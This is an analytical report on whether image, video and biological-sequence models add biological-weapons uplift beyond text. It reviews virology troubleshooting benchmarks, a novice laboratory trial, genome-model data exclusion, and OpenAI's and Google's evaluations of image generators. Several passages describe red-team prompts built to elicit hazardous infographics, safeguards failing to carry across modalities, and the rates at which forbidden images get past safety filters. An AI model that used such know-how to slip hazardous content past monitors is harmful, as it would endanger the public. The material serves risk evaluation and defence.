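This generator would score 95% on a benchmark that averages over checklist items and 54% on one that requires every item to be correct. To get the whole infographic right nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.1% of the time.

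Errors in an infographic are unlikely to be independent, however. If the text is too small to render, most of the steps will be illegible together, while a generator that reproduces a memorised infographic may get every step right. At a per-step accuracy of 95%, anywhere from 40% to 95% of twelve-step infographics could be entirely correct. The figure is 95% if the steps in each infographic are either all right or all wrong. It is 40% if no infographic has more than one error, because the twelve 5% error rates then add up to 60%. Only a test that grades complete infographics can narrow this range.

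Steps also differ in difficulty. If a generator has a 99% chance of getting each of ten easy steps right and a 75% chance for each of two difficult ones, its average accuracy is still 95%, but its chance of getting all 12 right falls to about 51%, assuming errors are independent. The difficult steps are likely to be those with numbers.

A baker can also ask for several posters and compare them. With three independent attempts, the version of a step that most posters agree on would be right 99.3% of the time, and all 12 steps would be right 92% of the time. This doesn't help if the generator has learned the wrong oven temperature, because it will print the same mistake on every poster. Comparing posters removes random rendering errors but not errors caused by gaps in knowledge, and a benchmark score usually doesn't distinguish between them.

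Not every error ruins the result. An experienced baker would notice an oven temperature of 22 °C and correct it, and a misspelled "flour" wouldn't affect the loaf. A beginner is less likely to notice a baking time of 25 minutes instead of 35. The 54% is the chance that the infographic has no errors. A particular person's chance of succeeding with it can be higher or lower.

### From school diagrams to laboratory work

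High scores on school science would not show that a generator can give accurate instructions for specialised laboratory work. Textbooks repeat the same few hundred diagrams, so a generator has had many chances to learn them, while a specialised protocol may appear rarely or never in its training data. The benchmarks also test whether the right parts are present, labelled and connected, but seldom whether a quantity or a waiting time is correct. They don't test knowledge of what to do when a step fails, which is much of what laboratory troubleshooting tests measure.

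Low scores don't rule out such competence either. An overall score includes subjects unrelated to laboratory work. Gemini 3 Pro Image's 51% on the Chinese half of KVBench averages roughly 70% in biology and chemistry with 10% in history. The most common errors Zhao and colleagues found were missing or superfluous objects, and a set of instructions may need few objects. A numbered list on a plain background is much easier to lay out than a cross-section of a cell with 20 labels. If a language model supplies the wording, the generator only has to copy it legibly. A generator could therefore fail a school biology test because its arrows point the wrong way, yet print a short protocol correctly. It could also draw a flawless cell but get a critical temperature in a protocol wrong.

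## What pictures, video and biological sequences add to text

An image generator that draws a procedure correctly provides no uplift if a chatbot or website would have supplied the same instructions. The picture adds something only if it conveys what words convey badly. The same test applies to other kinds of data. A model might give a better diagnosis from a photograph than from a written description, a video might teach a hand movement, and a model trained on DNA might design something that no text describes. The evidence is strongest for photographs given to a model that answers in text.

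### Diagnosing a failure from a photograph

To give the oven temperature for white bread, a model needs one fact. To explain why a loaf failed, it has to choose between possible causes on the evidence of that particular loaf, and a beginner may not know which details count as evidence. Suppose a baker writes that the loaf is dense, and that dead yeast and too short a rise are equally likely causes. Both make a loaf dense, so the message favours neither. A photograph might show a few large tunnels in an otherwise tight crumb. If that pattern is four times as common after a short rise as with dead yeast, then

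odds after = odds before × P(pattern | short rise) / P(pattern | dead yeast) = 1 × 4 = 4

and the chance that the rise was too short goes from 50% to 80%. An experienced baker would have mentioned the tunnels and could have got the same diagnosis in words. The photograph mostly helps people who don't know what to mention, and many capability thresholds are about exactly those people.

Virologists troubleshoot in much the same way. They show colleagues pictures of their cells or gels, share pages of their lab notebooks and ask what to try next, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The Virology Capabilities Test imitates these conversations. SecureBio collected over 500 questions that 68 experts had drawn from their own lab work, had other experts review them double-blind, and dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322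 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for three of Amazon's models. The other scores below are SecureBio's own.

| Who or what took the test | Score (%) |
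|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 1.0 Pro | 15 |
| Expert virologists, on questions in their own field | 22.1 |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Lite | 29 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0 |

When SecureBio tested the GPT-5.5 version, it outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The experts' average was low partly because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual specialists often disagreed with it. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. It also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it isn't obvious which is right.

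A model's score on the whole test gives only a minimum for its score on the image questions. Even if the GPT-5.5 version got all 101 text-only questions right, it would have needed about 66 of the 221 image questions, or 30%, to reach 52.0% overall. For Nova 2.0 Lite the minimum is zero, because 29% of 322 is about 93 questions, fewer than the number without images. Testers can also leave the images out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers only the 101 text-only questions, so its score reflects how well the model answers written virology questions and is not evidence that it can interpret a photograph.

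A model may answer an image question correctly without relying much on the image. Each question also describes the experiment in text, and a model trained on enough virology text might guess the usual cause from that description alone. Testers could measure how much the score depends on vision by removing the pictures and seeing how far it drops. SecureBio's account of the test does not include this comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that models can troubleshoot virology, but weaker evidence that their performance depends on the photographs.

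It is also unclear how much any of this would help a novice. Experts wrote the questions, chose the photographs and knew which details to include. SecureBio acknowledges that asking such detailed questions takes considerable expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can take beginners far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which they then most need an expert. This claim about how people learn is plausible, but the benchmark can't settle it because no beginners take part.

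### Amazon's test with pictures of chemicals

Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite, a model that takes in text, images and video, on pictures of chemical structures. Subject experts chose 105 chemicals, classed them as dangerous, safe or contested, and paired them with varied structure drawings, some of them noisy. They wrote questions about each chemical, with correct answers for the safe ones and refusal criteria for the dangerous ones. The model had to recognise the chemical from the picture, assess its hazards, decide whether to answer, and answer correctly if it did.

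Nova 2.0 Lite's accuracy was between those of Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier, and it handled dangerous requests more safely than Nova Premier. A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret on this test because a model can lose marks either by failing to recognise a molecule, which makes it less dangerous, or by recognising a dangerous one and answering anyway.

Unlike the photograph of a loaf, a drawing of a chemical structure usually adds no information beyond what text can give. Chemists have standard notations that express the same structure as a line of text, and DeepSeek-OCR learned to convert drawings into one of them, so the drawing only saves the user some typing. Testing a model with structure drawings is more useful as a check on safeguards. Unlearning in one modality often fails to carry over to another, so a developer can't assume that a model that refuses a question about a named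 chemical will also refuse when the chemical is shown in a picture.

Amazon also commissioned an uplift study from the firm Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants. Nova 2.0 Lite fell below Amazon's threshold, but it meaningfully improved the technical parts of attack plans involving radiological materials, so Amazon added safeguards. Krishna and colleagues don't separate help that came through pictures from help that came through text.

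None of these tests requires a model to draw. A vision-language model may be able to tell from a photograph why a culture died, while the image generator paired with it can't depict a healthy one. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer between recognising and drawing, even within one model.

### Demonstrations and hands-on skill

The case for pictures and video as output rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but find hard to put into words. Anthropic counts subtle visual cues that a reaction has reached the right stage as tacit knowledge, along with parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down. In baking, the instruction "knead until the dough is smooth and elastic" tells a beginner very little. A film of a baker shows how she folds and turns the dough, how hard she seems to push and how the surface changes over ten minutes. It doesn't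 show how sticky the dough feels, or why she stopped unless she explains. A single picture can show the finished dough but none of the movement.

A large laboratory trial provides some evidence for this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

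The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, and with so few successes the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Their 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

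Other measures favoured the models somewhat. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. More people in the group with models also completed the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pooled the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little. Newer models may help more, but the trial can't show how much.

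About 60% of the trial participants who were given access to models uploaded at least one image to them. The count covers OpenAI's and Google's products but not Claude, whose exported data didn't include files, so some of the remaining 40% may have uploaded images too. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't show that photographs are useless, since people who were struggling may have sent more of them. The published count covers only uploads, so it doesn't show whether diagrams drawn by a model helped anyone.

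In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more effectively than a text conversation. This fits the claim about tacit knowledge, but what people found helpful can differ from what helped them. Both groups could also watch videos and search for images throughout, so the trial did not compare learning with and without demonstrations. Testing the claim properly would require a group that learned from text alone.

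### Recorded and generated demonstrations

YouTube already has videos of real people doing the work. A generated video or picture adds something only if it improves on these and is accurate. Image generators still get many labels and relations wrong in scientific figures, and a novice could not easily tell whether a movement in a generated video was correct.

Generated video demonstrations are likely to be least reliable for rare and dangerous procedures, where good ones would be most useful. There may be no film of such a procedure, which would leave a model without recordings of it to train on. Common techniques have been filmed many times, so a model has plenty of training data, but a generated video adds little to the recordings that already exist.

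A specialised procedure often consists mostly of ordinary steps, so a video generator that has learned the common versions of those steps might still depict each one well. A language model could supply the order and the quantities. The hazardous knowledge would then come from text, and the video would add the handling. A developer who expects this would need to test the language model and the generator together.

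A beginner who has never seen a piece of equipment may also find a diagram of how it fits together easier to follow than a written description. But anyone with a search engine can find photographs of common equipment, and the internet group in the trial by Hong and colleagues also had image search. A generated diagram should therefore be compared with everything else a person can look up, including pictures.

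### Is tacit knowledge really a barrier?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the argument, common among people who play down the risk from chatbots, that making a weapon requires skills nobody can learn from text. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the think tank RAND, they warn that safety assessments based on this argument may create a false sense of security.

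They started with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and with past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these examples, they worked out which elements of success in a technical project a language model can describe in words. They then held long dialogues with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a procedure for producing a dangerous virus. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

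The Norwegian case refutes the strongest version of the barrier, that nobody can learn such work without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about how often people succeed, because picking a successful case leaves out everyone who tried and failed. It also involved explosives, which limits what it can show about viruses. The dialogues show what models can explain in words, but nobody tested whether a novice could follow those explanations in a laboratory.

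The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest available check on this barrier. In it, 73 of 77 people with language models failed to complete the core tasks, as expected if the barrier is real, but a lack of hands-on skill alone doesn't explain the pattern of failure. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the people without a language model managed it. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, though their own planning figure for the group was 53%. The same group found it much harder to assemble DNA, which requires people to work out which pieces and reagents they need. The models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for this task, so incorrect explicit information caused a good part of the trouble.

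Anthropic similarly took the good results of its eight-person pilot as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many have assumed. Participants in both studies worked in equipped laboratories and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials, so the results provide little evidence about how hard it is to get either. And someone with a strong motive might persist for much longer than eight weeks of half-days.

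Results differ for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* compared novices with and without language models on several benchmarks and found a statistically significant difference on all but one, a long virology task. The contrast with laboratory results suggests that novices need more than good answers to complete an experiment. They may lack manual skill or the ability to notice that an answer is wrong, which laboratory work requires far more often than benchmarks do.

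The outcome of this dispute affects how much image and video models could matter. If Brent and McKelvey are right that words are enough, text models already pose most of the risk and pictures would add little. If tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, text models are less dangerous, but a tool that conveyed such knowledge in pictures would matter more. Someone who cites tacit knowledge to dismiss the risk from chatbots therefore still has to consider that models might generate accurate demonstrations.

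### Models trained on DNA and proteins

A picture of a page contains words that someone could have typed. A genome contains patterns that nobody has ever fully described in words, and models trained on biological sequences can learn them directly. Such a model treats DNA as a long string of four letters, A, C, G and T, and many of them train by predicting each letter from the ones before it. The probability of a sequence of n letters is then

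p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model can generate new sequences by drawing letters one at a time from these probabilities. The probabilities can also be a rough test of whether a mutation is damaging. If changing one letter makes a sequence much less probable, the change may be damaging, because organisms with damaging mutations tend to die out, which leaves few examples of those mutations in the training data.

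Evo 2 is a large genome model of this kind, with openly available weights and training data from across the tree of life. Its input and output are both DNA letters, so it can propose a stretch of DNA, but it has no instructions for making that DNA, putting it into a cell or keeping the cell alive. Similarly, a model trained only on the ingredient weights of successful loaves might propose a good new bread without any representation of an oven. Its output would be of little use to anyone who didn't already know how to bake.

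A biological sequence model mainly helps people who already know what to ask for and how to judge a proposed design and test it in a laboratory. It might give them a design that doesn't exist in nature or in any publication. The usual worry about chatbots is instead that they might bring novices up to the level of a competent student.

Testers can't put a written quiz to such a model, so they look for knowledge in other ways. One method is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model while it processes a sequence. If h is that list of numbers, the probe computes

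score = w · h + b

and a small set of labelled examples fixes the weights w and the constant b. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes (2026)* applies probes to Evo 2 to look for antimicrobial resistance in metagenomic data, meaning DNA from samples that contain many organisms at once. The purpose is defensive. If a simple probe can predict a trait well, the model's internal numbers already carry information about it, although the model has no word for the trait. In this respect a genome model resembles the image generators that could draw a jersey number but not state it.

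Protein models work with strings of amino acids and the three-dimensional shapes they fold into. AlphaFold 3 predicts a shape from a sequence, and ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that should fold into a given shape. A picture is a poor substitute for either. Biologists often draw proteins as coloured ribbons, and an image generator can learn what these drawings look like, but they leave out the sequence that a laboratory would need.

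Language models can make these tools usable for people with less training. SecureBio's ABLE evaluation gives a language model access to biological tools, including these two, and sets it nine tasks, from planning to checking the finished design, in a protein-design workflow that could have harmful uses. The pre-release GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models once SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so many tasks that the remaining data supports only limited conclusions. As such systems improve, developers will have less reason to assess the language model and the sequence model separately.

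### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, which infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. *GENERator (2025)* describes Evo 2 as covering viral genomes, which is consistent with the exclusion because many viruses infect bacteria. Developers can filter DNA more cleanly than web images because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, whereas the caption of a scanned page may not show what the page is about.

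Scores from *ViroBench (2026)*, a benchmark of viral genomics tasks, are consistent with weak ability in this area. Eight Evo 1, Evo 1.5 and Evo 2 models had match scores between 24.9 and 27.3 when generating the protein-coding parts of viral genomes. If the match score is the percentage of letters that agree with the real sequence, as its name suggests, the models did about as well as guessing among four letters, which would score about 25. A low match doesn't prove that a generated sequence wouldn't function, because two quite different stretches of DNA can encode working proteins. The scores also can't show whether the exclusion caused the weakness.

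Excluding viruses from a model's training data may not be a lasting barrier, for two reasons. Viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, so some of what a model learns from other genomes also applies to them. And when developers release a model's weights, other people can train it further on the excluded data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models (2025)* sets out tests for both, using the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. The tests measure whether further training on some of the excluded viruses improves the model on others, how well it predicts the effects of mutations before and after that training, and whether probes can predict virulence from its internal representations. A developer would need results from tests like these before treating exclusion as a limit on what the model can do, even after further training.

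### The modalities compared

The ratings of evidence in this table are judgements based on the studies above.

| Modality | What it conveys | Who gains most | How testers measure it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Facts, steps, reasons and answers to follow-up questions | Novices and people working outside their field | Quizzes, expert red-teaming, controlled trials | Strong for knowledge; weak for success in a laboratory |
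| Images as input | Details of a particular result that the user can't describe | People already doing laboratory work who get stuck | Virology Capabilities Test, Amazon's chemical-structure test | Good that models answer such questions; weak that the image makes the difference |
| Pictures as output | Layout, and what a result should look like | Beginners who have never seen the equipment | Image-mode tests, graded for accuracy | Weak for any advantage over text and image search |
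| Video as output | Movement, timing and visible change | Beginners learning manual techniques | Trials comparing video with text | Weak, and based on ratings of recorded films |
| Biological sequences and structures | Patterns for designing and judging DNA and proteins | Specialists, and language models that can run the tools | Sequence generation, mutation prediction, probes, agent tasks | Moderate that models encode biological traits; weak that excluding data is a lasting barrier |

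## What developers found when they tested image generators for biological risk

OpenAI has twice examined what biological content its image generators can produce. In April 2026, an expert judged some pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 accurate enough that they might help a novice. In September, the newer Images 2.5 models stayed below the company's capability threshold on a different kind of test. Google DeepMind relied instead on tests of language models related to its image generators.

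### An expert's review of finished pictures

According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the company wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins (poisons that living things produce). At OpenAI's request, a bioweapons expert assessed the pictures and found that "in limited cases" they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks.

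In 2023, OpenAI considered the risk from DALL·E 3 minimal, partly because its pictures were inaccurate. That reasoning holds only if a generator gets this kind of content wrong nearly every time, so a few accurate pictures are enough to undermine it. The different-risk view therefore loses one of its main arguments.

The review is weaker evidence of uplift, because uplift depends on what else the novice could have used. Google's specialists had a summary of what the internet alone would provide at each stage when they red-teamed Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI mentions no such baseline for the pictures. An accurate infographic could have passed the expert's review even if it added little to what anyone could quickly find with a search engine.

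OpenAI also didn't report how many prompts it wrote, how many pictures the expert saw or how many of them caused concern. "Limited cases" could mean two pictures in 20 or two in 2,000. If a request produces an accurate picture one time in 20, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A novice would then have to pick it out from the inaccurate ones, which is hard without already knowing what the picture was supposed to show. OpenAI mentions only one expert, and a second might have judged the same pictures differently. Virologists who took SecureBio's troubleshooting test often disagreed with its answer key.

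OpenAI responded by setting safeguards for Images 2.0 as if the model had High capability in biology, meaning it could give novices meaningful help. It did not conclude that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had taken the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence of meaningful help when it decided to treat that launch as High.

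### How OpenAI tested its filter

OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and applied it to everything that goes into or comes out of Images 2.0. It trained a safety reasoning model to judge content against its policies, and this model checks each image and stops generation if it detects a violation. OpenAI also combines these checks with other signals and human review to find patterns of misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved.

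To test this monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images in the biological risk category. The number is easy to misread. It describes the test of the filter, not the expert's review, and OpenAI doesn't reveal where the images came from. The company reports that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text-based systems for biological risk. These are the usual measures of a filter:

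recall = hazardous images flagged / all hazardous images

precision = hazardous images flagged / all images flagged

OpenAI didn't publish precision or recall in the card for either this monitor or the text systems, so "comparable" performance could be good or poor. A set of 772 hazardous images is large enough to measure a recall of 95% to within about 1.5 percentage points. The claim about precision is more puzzling, because if all 772 images were hazardous, any monitor that flagged at least one would have 100% precision. OpenAI presumably used harmless images as well, or counted some borderline ones as part of the category.

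Precision on a test set also doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where hazardous images are presumably rare. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Suppose one in a million of these is hazardous, and a monitor catches 90% of the hazardous ones but wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. It would catch 3,600 hazardous images a week and block about 400,000 harmless ones, for a precision of under 1%. A company might accept that many errors, but it couldn't treat a single flag as good evidence that a user intended harm. That is a reason to look for patterns instead.

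### Answers drawn inside a picture

In September, OpenAI tested the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, by adapting biology and cybersecurity evaluations it already used for language models. For each task, the model had to generate an image containing a scratchpad, where it worked through the problem, and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using the original evaluation's criteria. Neither model crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept treating both as if they were High in biology, with the same kind of policy and monitor as before.

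The scratchpad is a sensible addition because a language model can reason in text before it answers, which puts an image generator that has to answer straight away at a disadvantage. BAGEL drew invented facts correctly far more often after writing out its reasoning. How much a scratchpad inside the picture helps probably depends on the generator's design. An autoregressive model can base its answer on working it has already drawn, whereas a diffusion model refines the whole picture together, so the working and the answer take shape at the same time. OpenAI doesn't give the design of Images 2.5 in the card. The working also leaves less room for a legible answer.

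Grading only the final answer makes the test easy to score but narrows what it measures. If a four-option question asks why a loaf came out dense and the correct answer is C, a picture with a clear "C" gets full marks even if the scratchpad is gibberish, while one with ten lines of good reasoning and a smudged letter gets none. The test therefore measures whether a generator can reach and print an answer, but not whether it can lay out 12 legible steps for someone to follow, unless the answer itself has to be a procedure.

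OpenAI didn't name the evaluations it adapted, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model that the company assessed on medicinal chemistry and genomics, lists the kinds of tests it might have used. They include an open-ended version of ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory protocols), TroubleshootingBench, a biorisk knowledge test and multi-select virology questions. Some of these would suit an image generator much better than others, because a multi-select answer needs only a few legible letters, while an open-ended one may need a paragraph of small text.

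Nor did OpenAI publish the number of questions, the scores, or the score that would have crossed the threshold, so a model just below the line and a model nowhere near it would produce the same statement. The reason for a low score matters as well. A generator's score in an image-mode test is roughly

P(right answer in the picture) = P(right answer) × P(prints it correctly, given the right answer)

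If a generator works out 80% of the answers and prints 70% of those correctly, it scores 56%. With a hypothetical threshold of 60%, it would fall below the threshold when answering in pictures but above it when answering in text. The next version could then cross the threshold in pictures by printing its answers more accurately, even if its knowledge of biology had not improved.

OpenAI publishes much more about biological risk when it releases a text model than when it releases an image generator. Turner (2026) writes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of that card. That section alone is more than twice the length of the entire Images 2.5 card. He quotes details such as the source of one test, which was 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. OpenAI has also let outsiders test some text models before release. SecureBio's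 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one such test, for which OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but SecureBio chose its own methods. Neither image card names an outside organisation that tested the generator for biological risk.

### Do the two OpenAI results conflict?

OpenAI found in April that an image generator might give novices some uplift, and in September that a more advanced generator fell short of giving them meaningful help. The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI tested the generators on different tasks.

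| | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draw something that could help a novice make a dangerous substance | Answer existing biology questions inside a picture |
| What counted | The content of the picture | The final answer only |
| Basis for judgement | A bioweapons expert's opinion | The original evaluations' grading criteria |
| Finding | Some pictures accurate enough for possible uplift | Below the High threshold |
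| Safeguards in biology | As if High | As if High |

The results are compatible because the April finding is about the best pictures and the September finding is about performance across whole tests. Suppose a generator gets four out of 50 hazardous infographics right. An expert could call those four pictures "limited cases" of concern, but the generator's 8% score would be far below the threshold on a test that required half the pictures to be right. OpenAI also said only that it would apply the safeguards as if Images 2.0 were High, not that it was High.

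Images 2.5 probably still has the ability that worried the expert. OpenAI advertises better infographic accuracy and layout for it, and nothing in the card suggests that the company removed biological knowledge. If the expert repeated the April review on Images 2.5 with the safeguards off, they would probably again find some accurate pictures. OpenAI reports no such review, and no test of Images 2.0 like the one in September. Either would help show how much of the difference in results came from the model and how much from the test method.

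The April review is closer than the September test to the risk people worry about, because a novice would use the whole infographic. The September test is easier to repeat and depends less on one person's opinion, but a score below High doesn't rule out that a few pictures could help someone. OpenAI's decision to keep the safeguards is consistent with that possibility, though they already existed and were probably easy to keep.

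Neither result settles much about chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework has one category for biological and chemical risk, but the company described the September tests only as biological. The April prompts covered dangerous substances "such as biotoxins", and OpenAI did not say whether they also included synthetic chemicals. A generator could easily do better at biology than chemistry, or the reverse.

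### From an argument to a test in cybersecurity

In April, OpenAI set cybersecurity aside because image models can't run code. It wrote that it had no evidence of meaningful risk, but it reported no test that could have produced any. In September it ran such a test and found that both models were below the High threshold.

The test was the better choice, because a generator that can print a recipe can in principle print a program, which a user can copy out of the picture and run. The generator's inability to execute code limits only what it can do by itself. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, but the change sets a small precedent for biology. For one release OpenAI argued from the type of tool, and about five months later it relied on a measurement instead.

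### The image model and the system around it

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a standard mode and a thinking mode, which adds reasoning and web search. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model's knowledge ends in December 2025 and that it needs live search to render later events and products accurately. So if a poster it generates gives an oven setting for a bread machine released in March 2026, that setting almost certainly came from the prompt or a search, not from the image model's training.

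OpenAI doesn't specify which mode produced the pictures that the expert found accurate. If it was the standard mode, the image model probably had a good deal of the hazardous knowledge itself. If it was the thinking mode, a language model or a web page may have supplied the facts, and the image model may only have had to print them. The source doesn't matter to a user who gets a working recipe, but it matters a lot for uplift, because a recipe copied from a public web page adds little to what the user could have found with the same search.

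In September, OpenAI said its tests measured the models' answers through their "native image modality". This suggests that the models had to work out their answers while generating the image, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they had search or a separate reasoning step. If they didn't, the result applies to the image models themselves and could underestimate what a product with both can do.

Thinking can also make a system more cautious, as OpenAI's test of its general content policies shows. The company gave both modes of Images 2.0 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, and an automated grader judged the output.

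| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated a policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures that the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating pictures that the filters missed | 27 (0.9% of all pictures) | 58 (0.8% of all pictures) |

OpenAI attributes the lower rate of violations to training the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The filters caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, perhaps because the obvious ones no longer reached them. As a result, about the same proportion of forbidden pictures got past both the model's safety training and the filters.

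These figures combine all of OpenAI's content categories, so they don't measure biological risk specifically. They do show why assessing the finished product can mislead. Reasoning and search could make a system better at drawing an accurate hazardous infographic, while safety training makes it less likely to draw one. If OpenAI's expert saw pictures from a model whose safety training had already made some requests harmless, the "limited cases" would understate what the system could do without that training. OpenAI doesn't say what safety training the model had received by the time of the review.

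Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes another setting that could change a test result. Developers who use Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can choose how much the model plans before it generates a picture. More planning suits pictures with many elements or constraints, such as a procedure with a dozen labelled steps. A tester who left the setting on low might record failures that a user could avoid by raising it.

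### Google's reliance on a related model

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers severe risks in one sentence. The company evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, the model underlying the image generator, and found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level. The card contains no separate result for the generator, so the company inferred the generator's risk from the underlying model's result. Google DeepMind made the same kind of inference for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in February 2026.

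The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro Image is less direct than its model card suggests. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of the language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It then concluded from general capability tests and limited extra testing that the final version had not changed enough to need another full evaluation. The result for the image generator therefore depends on the assumptions that the final language model resembles the earlier one and that the image generator poses no more risk than the language model.

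Google relied on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert red-teaming, outside testing and early results from a laboratory trial that used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the tests it describes in this area required the model to answer with a picture. Its framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities". Drawing an accurate labelled diagram might count as such a capability, but Google doesn't discuss this in the image card.

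There is still a decent case for Google's inference. Answers to the open-ended questions were generally accurate but lacked the detail that a person with low or medium resources would need to act on them. The outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people some time but gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes set them back. If the text answers fell short because they lacked detail, an infographic of the same answer would normally fall short by more, since it has less room.

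That reply is weaker for visual details that written answers omit, and for anything a model can draw but not describe in words. Gemini 3 Pro Image also did fairly well on textbook biology and chemistry diagrams, at least with Chinese prompts, although such diagrams are far easier than specialised laboratory work.

Google DeepMind has people grade the factual accuracy of generated pictures, but its model cards don't show that it has used such grading to assess weapons risk. When human raters compared infographics from different generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image, with search switched on, scored 1,268 on the Elo scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1,162. The newer model would therefore win about 65% of comparisons between them. For factual accuracy in educational pictures, they scored 1,169 and 1,050 respectively. The company also had experts rate Gemini 3.1 Flash Image's answers to a subset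 of GenExam, a public benchmark.

OpenAI had relied on the same argument for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Google could still use it because its language models had stayed below the company's critical level. The argument doesn't work for a company that treats its language models as High, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Such a company has to assume its image generators are High too or examine the images they produce. OpenAI has done some of both with Images 2.0 and 2.5.

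### GIFs, video and downloadable models

Images 2.6 also makes short animations by generating a series of frames that loop as a GIF, according to Mediasat. This brings image generators closer to producing the kind of demonstration that may convey manual skill better than text.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI warns that an animation can violate its policies through movement or the order of frames even when each frame is acceptable. The company added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect. On 3,077 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the share of violating pictures that got past the safeguards was 1.72% for one version of the model and 2.14% for the other.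 The overall differences from Images 2.5 were not statistically significant. These results concern content policy, and Arab48 reports no biological finding from the card.

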